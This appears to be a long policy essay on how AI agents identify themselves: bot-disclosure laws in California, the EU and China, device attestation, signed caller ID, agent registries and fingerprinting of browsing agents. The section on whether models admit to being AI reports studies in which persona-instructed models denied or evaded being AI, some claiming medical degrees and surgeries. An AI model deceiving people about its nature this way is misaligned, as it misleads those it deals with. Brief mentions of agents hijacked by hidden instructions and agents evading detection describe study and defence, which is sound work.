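In 2025, California's legislature considered a simpler and broader rule. Every bot would have had to disclose itself before any interaction and answer truthfully when asked whether it was human, according to *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee conceded that bad actors probably wouldn't comply, but argued that labels on honest bots would still teach people how common bots are and make them more careful. Labels could also make people less careful, because those who are used to seeing them may assume an unlabelled message is from a human. A legislative committee held back the bill in August 2025, according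 to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

The committee's analysis also describes a California rule for telephone calls that requires more than the bot law. Before an automatic dialling machine plays a recording, a live person must give the business's name, address and telephone number and ask whether the listener consents to hear the recording. Someone with a complaint about such a call therefore knows which business is responsible, which they may not know if a bot discloses only that it is a bot.

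Since 2018, US states have begun regulating companion chatbots, which hold long personal conversations with their users. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, find that New York, California and Hawaii already have such laws in force, and that nine more states' laws take effect in 2027. The laws commonly require providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI, protect minors and respond to users in crisis. They would do little for a hotel clerk who receives a single email from an AI travel agent, because the agent is unlikely to count as a companion and the clerk isn't its user. More chatbot laws may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills this year.

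### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European rule is much broader and was written partly with agents in mind. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, began to apply on August 2, 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) confirms. Providers must design any AI system intended to interact directly with people so that those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. The rule applies whether or not anyone meant to deceive them.

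The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence or buy things. Under them, such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, so the clerk in Lisbon should learn that an AI wrote the email and that it works for Dana. A label at the top of the email would do. Neither a notice in the provider's terms and conditions nor a machine-readable mark that the clerk can't see would be enough on its own. The agent must also disclose itself whenever someone asks what it is or seems likely to be confused about it.

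Providers often can't predict whether an agent will interact with a person, so the Commission says they should build it to disclose itself wherever such an interaction is reasonably likely. If Dana properly reviews the email and sends it herself, it needs no label, because the clerk is then corresponding with her. Giving her the chance to review it isn't enough.

The duty to name the principal has a weaker legal basis than the rest. The European Commission's *Article 50* page gives the law's text, which requires that people be told they are interacting with an AI system but doesn't mention whose system it is. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, so a provider that labelled its agent but withheld Dana's name would have a decent argument that it had complied. Dana loses nothing when a hotel learns her name, since she has to give it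 at check-in anyway. A tenant could lose much more if her agent has to name her while asking twenty landlords whether they accept people on benefits.

Article 50 creates no register. The Commission mentions digital wallets as a way to store credentials that prove an agent's identity and authority. The EU is introducing these wallets for people and has proposed them for businesses. The Commission gives them only as an example of how to disclose, so a provider can use a plain sentence instead.

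Open-source systems have to comply too, but people who publish only components, such as a model or a software library, don't have to. If Dana built an agent from such components on her laptop, she might be the provider herself. The police may use an undercover AI agent if a law authorises it.

### China's labels on content

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover content more than conversations. Services that generate text, images, audio or video must add a hidden label to the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a number identifying the content. In many cases, they must also add a label that people can notice. Online platforms must check for these labels and tell users when a post is, or may be, AI-generated.

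China is the only one of these jurisdictions that requires the label itself to be traceable to a provider. But the hidden label is stored in the document's metadata, so it is easy to lose. If Dana's agent wrote its request in a document and she pasted the text into an email, the email wouldn't include the metadata.

| Law | Who has to disclose | What they disclose | To whom | Identifier or register |
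|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | Anyone using a bot to deceive in a sale or election | That it is a bot | The person it deals with | None |
| Twelve state companion chatbot laws | The chatbot's provider | That it is AI | Its users | Not among the common duties |
| EU, Article 50 | The system's provider | That it is AI and, in the Commission's view, whom it acts for | Anyone it deals with directly | No register; credentials are optional |
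| China, 2025 | The service that generates the content, and platforms | That the content is AI-generated | Viewers and platforms | Provider's name or code and a content number, in metadata |

### Seven years with almost no enforcement

There appears to be no published case enforcing California's 2018 law. Private citizens can't sue under it. According to Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019), the state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation, but only under an older unfair competition law.

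The legislature also made violations hard to find. Epiq, a legal services company, reports that earlier versions of the bill would have required companies to let users report bots, to decide within 72 hours whether to act, and to pass the details to the attorney general. The legislature removed those requirements, and the final law imposes no duties on online platforms. Schwartz (2019) notes that legislators expected enforcement to cost the state only tens of thousands of dollars, which would hardly pay for one investigator.

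The lack of cases is therefore poor evidence about how bots behave. Companies may have added notices to their chatbots to comply with the law, or they may have ignored it, knowing that nobody was checking and that intent is hard to prove. A researcher could find out by messaging the automated accounts of, say, 500 businesses and counting how many disclose that they are bots, but no such audit of the California law seems to exist.

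Owners of deceptive bots may still be liable under other laws. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that state attorneys general are policing AI products with long-standing rules on consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising. A company that used a bot to lie about a loan would probably be charged with false advertising, and a prosecutor would gain little by also charging that the company lied about using a bot, which is harder to prove.

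The EU has given Article 50 much stronger enforcement. Anyone affected can complain to a national authority, and the EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for small companies). There seem to be no published fines after four months, but this means very little because investigations of this kind usually take longer. A better early test would be to repeat the AI Agent Index, which found no documented default disclosure for 21 of 30 products at the end of 2025. If that number hasn't fallen much by the end of 2026, providers are probably not taking the duty seriously.

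### Whether models admit to being AI

Under the EU guidelines, an agent must answer truthfully when someone asks what it is. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this. Most of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They asked six models 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 sets of background instructions, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 7,000 written answers per model. Another AI model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 99% of a sample of 200.

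| Background instructions | Answers that clearly disclosed AI |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Nearly 100% for most models |
| Be a named person, such as Jane, aged 20 | Under 50% for most models |
| Be that person and never say you are AI | Under 1.5% for every model |
| The same, after a rule always to disclose when asked | Under 25% |

Evasive answers counted as failures, so these figures don't show how often the models lied. But the second row is worrying, because the instruction to be Jane doesn't mention hiding anything. A company might give its booking agent a name and an age to make it sound friendlier, and unintentionally break Article 50. The last two rows cover companies that do intend to hide that their agent is an AI, and they suggest that training did almost nothing to make these models resist such instructions.

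In ordinary use, people often don't ask directly whether they are talking to an AI. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 openly available models how they had acquired their expertise and what its limits were. Without a professional persona, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of 6,400 answers. With one, they did so in 36.2%. On the first question, models playing a financial adviser disclosed 35.4% of the time, and models playing a neurosurgeon only 3.8%. Some described a medical degree, a residency and thousands of operations.

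Diep then added a sentence to the neurosurgeon's instructions. "Always prioritize honesty" raised disclosure only from 22.7% to 26.2%. "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%, although the effect varied a lot and a few models disclosed slightly less often. Larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones.

Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and today's best models may well do better. But a provider that must comply with Article 50 still shouldn't rely on the model alone to disclose that it is an AI. If the software around the model puts a label at the top of every email, the clerk sees it whatever persona the model has.

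### How people treat a bot that discloses itself

Companies have had a commercial reason not to disclose their bots. In a 2019 field experiment, Xueming Luo and colleagues had chatbots or human workers make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Chatbots that didn't disclose themselves sold as much as skilled workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. Customers were curter with a disclosed bot and thought it knew less, although it was the same bot.

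Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found a similar penalty that year in a repeated game where each player does best by cheating a cooperative partner, but both do better by cooperating than by cheating each other. They told some participants the truth about whether their partner was a bot, and misled others. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing a bot. Participants remained prejudiced against bots even after many rounds with a cooperative one.

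Newer evidence suggests that a label doesn't always change how people respond. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments on public policy. They told some that an AI had written the argument, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. Nearly everyone believed the label, but it didn't significantly affect how much the argument changed their minds. Diep cites another experiment in which warning people about possible errors didn't reduce their trust in a chatbot that wrote with authority.

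These results are easier to reconcile if disclosure mostly affects whether people engage at all. Luo's customers could hang up, while the participants in the policy experiment had agreed to read the argument. If so, a label helps people avoid a bot they don't want to deal with, but gives them little protection once they are listening. The clerk in Lisbon is paid to answer guests, so he would probably answer Dana's agent too, perhaps a little more curtly. The sales calls took place before most people had used a capable chatbot, so the penalty for disclosure could be much smaller today.

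### Labels on social platforms

Social platforms can label automated accounts without a law requiring it. Their labels are most reliable when the platform controls how bots connect. Discord, a chat service, puts a badge on every account that a developer creates through its bot interface. On Mastodon, a social network run by many independent operators, an account's owner decides whether to tick a box saying that it is automated.

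In either case, someone can avoid the label by running software through an ordinary account. Most large platforms have rules on bots, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a 2024 study whose researchers easily created AI-driven accounts that the platforms neither detected nor removed.

*AI Agent Disclosure for ATProto*, a 2026 proposal for the network behind the social app Bluesky, would put much more into the label. Its author, penny.hailey.at, is an AI agent with a named human operator. Each agent would publish one small file at a standard address, where any app could find it. The file would have to identify the account as an AI, name its operator and list what it can do, such as posting or following people. It could also name the underlying model, list limits such as "cannot DM", and show whether a human approves each action.

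This one file serves as a label, a register entry and a permission report. But the agent or its operator writes all of it, and nobody checks it. The network can prove that the account published the file, but not that the named operator agreed to be responsible, so a malicious agent could name Dana as its operator. The network could fix this by having operators publish a matching file that lists their agents, so that an app could check both. The stated permissions would still be only a declaration, as they are in an employer's report copied from an agent card.

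The proposal is meant to let trustworthy agents distinguish themselves, on the assumption that deceptive ones will ignore it. Apps could then let people filter out AI accounts or look for them. But if many people filtered them out, agents that wanted an audience would have a reason not to publish the file.

### Agents that mostly deal with machines

Suppose Dana's agent sends 60 requests to the airline's website and three emails to the hotel. Article 50 covers the emails but hardly applies to the 60 requests, because no person receives them. The European Commission expressly excludes background calls between AI systems whose output isn't meant to reach a person. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) adds that purely machine-to-machine messages are also exempt from the separate duty to mark AI-generated content. The bot laws therefore leave most of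 an agent's traffic to voluntary schemes.

Extending the same duty to that traffic would be harder than it looks. A label without proof works on a person partly because there is seldom anything to gain by falsely claiming to be an AI, so the clerk can believe an email that says it is automated. Website operators usually want to know which bot is visiting, and a scraper has plenty to gain by claiming to be Google's crawler. A machine-readable label that names an agent therefore needs a signature, which none of these laws requires.

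Clerks and websites can also respond to a label differently. A clerk who sees it can ask a question, phone Dana or book the room. A website can apply one rule to every labelled request, and the cloaking study found that many sites already refuse requests from names they recognise as automated. A legislature that made agents label their web traffic would therefore also have to decide when a site may block them.

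The two kinds of traffic are also becoming harder to separate. The hotel may have its own AI answering email, with the clerk reading only the difficult messages. Dana's agent can't tell which of them will read its request. Under the Commission's approach it should include the label anyway, since a person is reasonably likely to see it. This takes little effort in an email, where one sentence can inform either reader. But if the hotel's software starts moving labelled emails to the bottom of the queue, Dana's agent will face the same penalty as on the web.

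## What device attestation and signed caller ID have achieved

Most labels and register entries are only as reliable as whoever runs the agent. Device attestation instead uses evidence from a chip that the operator can't easily alter, and phone makers already use it widely. Signed caller ID still relies on a company's word, but US law has required telephone companies to sign calls for about five years, long enough to see how they use the signatures.

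### How a machine proves what software it loaded

Suppose Dana's employer runs the travel agent on its own server, and the payment system should release card details only to a server with the approved software. Remote attestation would work roughly like this:

1. A manufacturer puts a secret key in a security chip, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The secret key never leaves the chip.
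2. When the server starts, each program computes a hash of the next one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It sends the hash to the chip before the next program runs.
3. The chip combines each hash with a value that it stores.
4. The payment system sends a random number that it has never used before.
5. The chip signs the stored value together with that number. Engineers call the result a quote.
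6. A verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the number, then looks for the stored value in a list of acceptable ones.

Software can't set the stored value directly. It can only make the chip compute

```
new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)
```

If someone has tampered with the operating system, the altered system's hash goes into the value before that system runs. The altered system can add more hashes but can't remove its own, and nobody knows a practical way to find additions that would return the value to an approved one. A restart clears the value, but the measurements then begin again.

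The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old quote. A compromised server could still forward the number to a clean server and return that server's quote, so the quote should also include the key of the encrypted connection in use.

Even a perfect attestation quote covers only what the server loaded. If an attacker exploits a flaw in an approved program an hour later, the stored value stays the same. This limit matters more for AI agents than for most software, because a hidden instruction can hijack an agent without changing any program file.

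Maintaining the list of acceptable values also takes work. The employer chooses the software on its one server, but the airline's visitors choose their own. If they used 20 versions of firmware, 10 operating systems and 15 browsers, the airline would face 3,000 combinations, and every update would add more. App makers and websites therefore rely on somebody else's list, usually Google's or Apple's.

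### Google's checks on Android phones

A bank's Android app can use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether it is running on a genuine phone. The bank's server supplies a fresh value, the app passes it to Google's software, and Google returns a verdict that the server can verify. Play Integrity replaced an older Google service, SafetyNet Attestation, which did much the same.

The verdict grades the phone at up to three levels. The middle level requires a version of Android that Google has certified. The strongest level requires proof from the hardware that the phone's startup was not tampered with and, on recent versions of Android, a security update from the past year.

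Google reported in early 2025 that apps using Play Integrity features had 80% less use from unverified and untrusted sources, on average, than other apps. The figure doesn't measure fraud, and the checks may not account for the whole difference, because companies that adopt them probably take other precautions too.

Device attestation causes the most problems for people who alter their phones. GrapheneOS, a security-hardened version of Android, fails the middle level because Google hasn't certified it, while a certified phone that has missed years of security updates can pass. A bank that requires the middle level may turn away a careful customer and admit someone whose phone is much easier to break into. The bank could use a separate Android function to recognise GrapheneOS, but it would then have to maintain part of the list itself.

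Some owners of altered phones still pass attestation checks by using keys extracted from other devices. Google can revoke a leaked key, but under Android's older rules, manufacturers put the same key in at least 100,000 phones so that nobody could use it to track one owner. Revoking it could make all of those phones fail attestation. A provider that signs for all its customers with one key faces a similar trade-off, because the shared key protects customers' privacy but makes it harder to block just one of them.

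### Apple's tokens and Google's abandoned web proposal

Apple's Private Access Tokens, released in 2022, give a website much less information. Suppose Dana opens the airline's website in Safari and the airline requests a token. Her Mac proves to Apple that it is a genuine device with an Apple account in good standing. Apple confirms this to an issuer, such as Cloudflare, which signs a token without seeing its final form. The airline can check the issuer's signature but can't tell which Mac is visiting, and Apple doesn't learn which website Dana is on. The token, a simple anonymous credential, can spare her the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

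Device attestation proves that the device is genuine, but not that a person is using it. If an agent is operating Safari on Dana's Mac, the airline may receive the same kind of token as when Dana browses herself. Apple limits how many tokens each device can get, so a fraudster who wants to look like 10,000 visitors needs a lot of hardware, but Dana's agent needs only her Mac.

In 2023, four Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have brought checks like Play Integrity's to the web. A website could have requested a signed statement about the visitor's browser and device from an attester, such as the maker of the operating system. The engineers hoped that sites would use these statements against fake ad views, bot accounts and cheating in games. The EFF and the makers of Firefox, Brave and Vivaldi objected that websites could choose which browsers to accept. Someone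 who wrote a new browser, or modified an existing one, might need an attester's approval before sites would open in it.

The engineers had anticipated this and suggested a "holdback", in which browsers would withhold the statement on a small share of visits. An airline that refused everyone without a statement might then lose 5% of its genuine customers. But the holdback would have made the scheme least useful to the websites that wanted it most, and critics doubted that the holdback would survive those websites' complaints. Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and kept a narrower version for media embedded in Android apps.

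Apple's tokens had drawn much less protest, even though websites could also refuse visitors who lacked them. Market share probably explains much of the difference, because a site that accepted only Apple devices would lose most of its visitors. It might keep nearly all of them if it accepted only what Google approved.

### What an agent could attest

A provider could keep its signing key in a chip on its own servers. This would make the key harder to steal, but the airline would learn nothing more than it does from an ordinary Web Bot Auth signature.

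The airline would learn more if the server attested the model. The server can hash the model's file as it loads, and the quote then shows which model is running. The provider can do the same for the agent software, its list of tools and its standing instructions. But the airline can't tell from a hash how an agent will behave. An overseer could make better use of the hash. The profile that Hadfield and colleagues propose would list an agent's models and the evaluations they have passed, and a quote could show that the agent runs the model the evaluators tested and not a cheaper replacement.

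A provider could also run the agent in an enclave, a part of the processor that isolates a program even from the machine's operator. Apple uses a related method for AI requests too large for an iPhone to process. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software from a public list can read it. Here the provider attests to the user which software it runs. Dana might value that more than the airline would, since her agent may handle her medical details.

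Enclaves are weaker against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed how to extract attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000, and then use the keys to forge attestations. A large provider can reduce this risk by locking its data centre, but that protection isn't available when an agent runs on its user's own laptop.

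Attestation has other problems there. If Dana changes one line of her open-source agent, its hash changes, and it drops off every list of acceptable software until someone approves the new version. People who build their own agents would then be in the same position as GrapheneOS users. If the agent operates her ordinary browser, the browser and operating system will both pass the check. The airline would have strong evidence that the copy of Chrome is genuine, and might take that as evidence that a human is using it.

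### From hardware-anchored to durable identity

Drake's Agent Identity Registry draft uses hardware to limit how many identities one party can create. The April 2026 version, which had "Hardware-Anchored Identity" in its title, argued that anyone who wanted N identities would have to buy N devices. But that version also accepted agents with only a software key, at its lowest level of trust, and anyone can generate a thousand such keys in a moment. The claim therefore held only for websites that refused agents at the lower levels.

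Drake has since retreated from it. Drake's third revision changed the draft's intended status from a standard to an experiment but kept the title. The version of October 27 is about "Durable Identity" and makes the one-device claim for only two of its five tiers:

| Tier | Where the agent's key is | Does each identity need its own device? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A physical TPM | Yes |
| Portable | A smart card or USB security key | Yes |
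| Enclave | A protected part of a processor | No |
| Virtual | A cloud company's protected key or simulated TPM | No |
| Declared | Ordinary software | No |

An agent enrols at the sovereign tier through a registrar, one of several competing companies that would check applicants. The registrar verifies the chip maker's certificate and sends a random value that only that chip can decrypt. It then has the chip create a signing key in answer to a fresh challenge, and checks that no other identity has ever used the chip. The procedure doesn't measure what software the machine loads. Drake says that an identity implies nothing about an agent's software, model, behaviour or safety.

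This would make it expensive to create many fake identities on a website that accepts only the top two tiers. If a security key costs $50, 200 identities would cost $10,000. But a data-centre server that runs 1,000 agents normally has one TPM, so it could support only one sovereign identity. And because the registry never lets a chip be enrolled again, Dana couldn't enrol a second-hand laptop at that tier if its previous owner had already enrolled it.

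The April version allowed several registries, but the October version allows only one, because with several, the same chip could get a new identity from each. That registry still depends on honest registrars, since a dishonest registrar could add chips that don't exist.

The main difficulty for accountability is that a sovereign identity is tied to a chip, not a person. The central record excludes the operator's contact details, though a registrar may hold them, and an agent can enrol without a human operator. Nobody can revoke an identity as punishment. Websites can refuse it, but if an agent books 300 airline seats and doesn't pay, the airline might have nobody to bill.

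The draft is also largely untested. Drake operates all three services that the draft lists as implementations. The reference registrar still enrols TPMs by an older method, and Drake has tried the new method on only four chips.

### How telephone companies sign calls

Signed caller ID has been tried on a far larger scale. A scammer can make a call appear to come from the victim's bank, because older telephone systems accept whatever number the caller supplies. Under a US framework called STIR/SHAKEN, the company that puts a call on the network signs the number and adds a letter (A, B or C) to show how much it knows about the caller. The company that receives the call checks the signature and can use the letter to help decide whether to block the call or mark it as spam.

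*Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) defines the three levels. It is a set of proposals from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) shows how often each level appears. Its publisher, TransNexus, sells anti-robocall software and collects the figures from hundreds of telephone companies that use the software.

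| Level | What the signing company asserts | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among these calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer but hasn't verified the right to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It has no relationship with the caller, or can't meet the conditions for A or B | 8.0% | 7.8% |

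In total, 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share TransNexus has recorded. The three levels add up to only 47.5%, and its summary doesn't explain the difference. The signed share has risen quickly from 38.0% in September 2025 (TransNexus, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025*, 2025).

The grades are somewhat informative, since a call with a C is about five times as likely to be a robocall as one with an A. But many robocalls arrive signed. If TransNexus's overall robocall rate of 3.2% includes unsigned calls, as its wording suggests, about 320 of every 10,000 calls are robocalls. Of these, 54 arrive with an A, 22 with a B and 62 with a C, so at least 43% arrive signed. Nearly as many robocalls have an A as a C because A is by far the most common grade.

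On the same assumption, a telephone company that refused every unsigned call would block 4,520 of the 10,000, and at most 182 of those would be robocalls. A missing signature is not a sensible reason to suspect a call while so many legitimate calls are unsigned.

### Why so many calls are still unsigned

STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls over internet protocols, so calls that pass through older equipment can lose their signatures. TNS, a company that analyses call traffic, found that in 2025 the largest US carriers signed 85% of the traffic between them, while smaller carriers signed 17.5%.

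Registering more companies didn't immediately raise the share of calls that were signed. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs the framework, reports that more than 550 providers joined in 2025, mostly between June and September, after the FCC required companies to sign with their own certificates. Yet TransNexus found that the share of signed calls fell to an 18-month low in September. The number of registered companies is a poor measure of how much traffic they sign, and the same would be true of agent providers.

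### When the signer vouches for the wrong caller

A telephone company chooses the attestation letter for its own paying customers' calls, and under the technical standard it also decides what counts as a right to use a number. In 2024, the FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given an A to 3,978 robocalls with a faked number and an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had simply accepted its customer's assurance about the numbers.

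Other evidence suggests that this is common. The FCC cites an American Bankers Association study of 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare companies. More than half carried an A or a B. It also cites a filing in which Numeracle, a seller of caller-identity services, reported that 48% of illegal calls have an A. In August 2026, the ten providers with the highest proportion of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed, according to TransNexus. In July, they had given an A to almost all the calls they signed (TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026)).

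Honest signers sometimes give calls false grades. In *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (2026), the lawyer told a House subcommittee about roughly 45 investigations of faked calls that carried an A grade because criminals had broken into a legitimate calling platform. Web signatures have the same problem when an agent is hijacked.

Other problems arise because companies resell telephone service. The company that signs a call may know only the reseller, which may know only another reseller, and none of them has checked the person calling. The same problem arises whenever an agent starts a subagent. If the subagent's provider signs the request to the airline, it can truthfully say that it knows its customer, Dana's agent, but it may never have heard of Dana. On the telephone scale, that signature would deserve a B at best, and the provider would have a commercial reason to claim an A.

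### What signing has improved

Signatures have been most useful for tracing bad calls. Each signature identifies the company that put the call on the network, so investigators no longer have to work back through every company that carried it. STI-GA and Rupy both say this has made tracing faster, though neither gives a figure. Rupy helped set up the industry's tracing group, which reported that 95% of the traces it completed in 2022 led to some action. Nearly 70% ended with the caller cut off or warned.

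Cutting callers off can work quickly. Rupy describes a campaign that made more than five billion calls about car warranties in three months of 2021. When the FCC told telephone companies to act against it, the calls fell by 80% within a day. The drop came from the FCC's orders rather than the signatures, but such orders depend on knowing which companies to address. This is decent evidence that a register of providers is worth having even if it names no users.

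Even a correct signature often gives the person who answers little information. The FCC acknowledged in October 2025 that signing can show whether a caller faked the number but often doesn't show who is calling.

### Removing bad signers

STI-GA can revoke the token that a company needs to obtain signing certificates. In 2025, the framework's administrator revoked the tokens of 99 companies for not paying fees and another 99 for not supplying the data used to calculate those fees. The FCC had ordered the removal of more than 2,000 entries from its robocall database, but only seven more companies faced revocation after their entries were deleted. STI-GA says that few of the companies with deleted entries were in its framework, and that some soon filed again or had another valid entry. Its annual report mentions no revocation for giving calls a false grade.

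Trusty (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, judged that after about five years companies had followed the framework inconsistently, with uneven results. The FCC now proposes to write the three levels into its rules, specify how a company must verify a customer's right to a number, and require STI-GA to investigate suspicious signers. It also asks whether ten business days is too short or too long to review the evidence against a company. An agent sending one request a second would send about 1.2 million requests in that time.

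## Whether announcing helps against agents that hide or impersonate

Revoking a certificate works only against bad actors who sign their requests. An agent built to do harm can leave its requests unsigned and stay off every register. Opponents of a duty to announce think this defeats the idea, because the duty would fall on people who were never the problem. In *FP-Agent*, a study of how websites can detect browsing agents, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) call Web Bot Auth's signatures a useful step, but point out that malicious operators can avoid identifying themselves and that even well-meaning ones may not do it consistently.

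They are right about malicious operators. But some agents go unannounced because nobody bothered to identify them, some act under somebody else's identity, and some announce themselves properly and still do damage. Announcing has a different effect in each case.

### Silence, theft and misbehaviour

Carelessness is probably the most common reason agents don't identify themselves. Suppose the three-person company behind travel-agent.example hasn't got round to signing its requests. It has nothing to hide, and the same may be true of many products in the AI Agent Index that document no default disclosure. A software default, the threat of a fine under Article 50 or guaranteed access for registered agents could each lead the company to identify its agent.

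None of these measures would change the behaviour of a ticket tout who runs agents in ordinary browsers so that the airline takes them for customers. A register affects the tout only if the airline, or a company the tout depends on, refuses to deal with unannounced agents. Some people also disguise their software for legitimate reasons, as The Markup did when it investigated Amazon with crawlers that posed as shoppers.

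An impersonator presents a stolen or borrowed identity. Signatures work well against a tout who only copies the travel agent's name, but fail if the tout has stolen the travel agent's private key, which Web Bot Auth cannot revoke. The tout might also break into a customer's airline account and run an AI agent there, in which case the airline sees only the customer. A register can make this worse at first by leading investigators to the victim.

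Finally, a properly registered agent can sign every request and still reserve 300 seats it never pays for. Announcing doesn't prevent this, but it gives the airline someone to call, and an overseer can compare the reservations with a permission report.

| Case | Register | Signed requests | Permission report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless silence | Helps if registering is easy or brings a benefit | Help once the provider turns signing on | Helps the owner notice forgotten agents |
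| Deliberate silence | Helps only where others refuse unregistered agents | Help only where others refuse unsigned requests | No help |
| Stolen or borrowed identity | May lead to the victim | Stop a copied name, but not a stolen key | Can expose actions outside the victim's usual role |
| Registered agent that misbehaves | Leads to whoever is responsible | Let a website block or contact the provider | Shows whether the agent exceeded its authority |

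### How much an unsigned request reveals

Supporters of announcing reply that hostile agents that deliberately stay silent should stand out more as honest ones start to sign, though how much more depends on who else is silent.

Suppose a website receives 1,000,000 requests in a day. People send 500,000 of them, honest agents send 490,000, and hostile agents that never sign send 10,000. The hostile share of the unsigned traffic is

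```
hostile / (people + honest agents that don't sign + hostile)
```

| Honest agents' requests that carry a signature | Hostile share of unsigned traffic | The same, if no people use the service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 of 1,000,000, or 1% | 10,000 of 500,000, or 2% |
| 90% | 10,000 of 559,000, or 1.8% | 10,000 of 59,000, or 17% |
| 99% | 10,000 of 514,900, or 1.9% | 10,000 of 14,900, or 67% |
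| All | 10,000 of 510,000, or 2% | 10,000 of 10,000, or 100% |

On a website that people also use, persuading every honest agent to sign its requests only doubles the hostile share of unsigned traffic, from 1% to 2%. People's browsers don't sign, so half a million requests from people remain in that traffic. A site that refused all unsigned requests would turn away 50 requests from people for each hostile one.

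On services that only software connects to, a missing signature can become strong evidence that a request is hostile, but most of the gain comes when nearly all honest requests are signed. When 90% of honest requests are signed, a service that refuses unsigned requests still turns away almost five honest requests for each hostile one. At 99%, it turns away about one honest request for every two hostile ones. The last honest providers to sign therefore matter a great deal, and they are likely to be hobbyists and small companies.

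Meunier and Major's draft of Web Bot Auth treats a missing signature as no evidence of bad intent. This is the right advice for ordinary websites, where a rise from 1% to 2% is some evidence but far too weak to act on. It would be too cautious for a booking interface that only software uses, once nearly all honest agents signed there.

A missing identifier also suggests that a visitor is illegitimate inside an employer's network, if every approved program has its own credential, and at a separate entrance built for agents. In both places, someone has made sure that innocent visitors have identification. A public website would have to ask people for personhood credentials or browser tokens before it could draw the same conclusion.

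All of this assumes that hostile agents never sign their requests. If half of the 10,000 hostile requests carried valid signatures, as many robocalls do, refusing unsigned requests would stop only the other half.

### Telling agents from people by their behaviour

A website could instead try to recognise which of its unsigned visitors are people. Two studies from 2026 tested this with fingerprinting, which combines many small details about a visitor's software and behaviour to work out what kind of visitor it is.

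Wang and colleagues built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum. They tested seven agents:

- OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent
- Anthropic's Claude for Chrome
- Perplexity's Comet
- Meta's Manus
- the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern

Each agent made 1,000 visits, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. The website recorded 418 features of the browser and machine, such as screen size and fonts, and 50 features of how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest.

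The classifier's F1 score combines how often it is right when it names a particular agent with what share of that agent's visits it finds. A perfect score is 1. With browser features alone, the classifier scored about 0.82, partly because three of the agents could look identical when they ran on the same computer. With behaviour alone, it scored 0.999. The students typed more slowly and much less evenly than the agents, and their pointers traced a path across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to what they clicked.

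Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, also looked at the network. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and three open-source agents (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern), along with people and three conventional crawlers. They recorded the timing of each visitor's requests, how it opened its encrypted connection, the headers it sent and how it behaved on the page. They designed some pages to bring out differences. One had a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel, and another had a quiz whose visible answers didn't match the labels in the page's code.

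Claude and Gemini looked almost the same on the network, but used the mouse and keyboard differently. With all four kinds of evidence, a simple decision tree identified every type of visitor correctly. After three requests, its F1 score was just over 0.6, so a website that has to decide immediately would make many mistakes. Wang and colleagues' combined classifier stopped improving after about a minute of activity, or about three minutes when it used behaviour alone.

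These scores would probably not hold up on a real website. When Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on the shop and the forum and tested it on flight booking, the score for behaviour alone fell to 0.63. Adding the browser features brought it back to 0.97, but for agents that ran on the researchers' own machines, those features mostly reflected the machines. The students used other computers, so the classifier could partly separate agents from people by recognising the researchers' machines. The airline would not have that clue if Dana's agent ran on Dana's laptop.

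The classifier also had to assign every visit either to one of the seven agents or to a person, so it wasn't designed to identify an eighth agent. More importantly, none of the seven was trying to avoid detection. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race as agents come to behave more like people, and a ticket tout would have far more reason to join it than a careless company would. For now, the results are much better evidence that websites can find careless agents than hostile ones.

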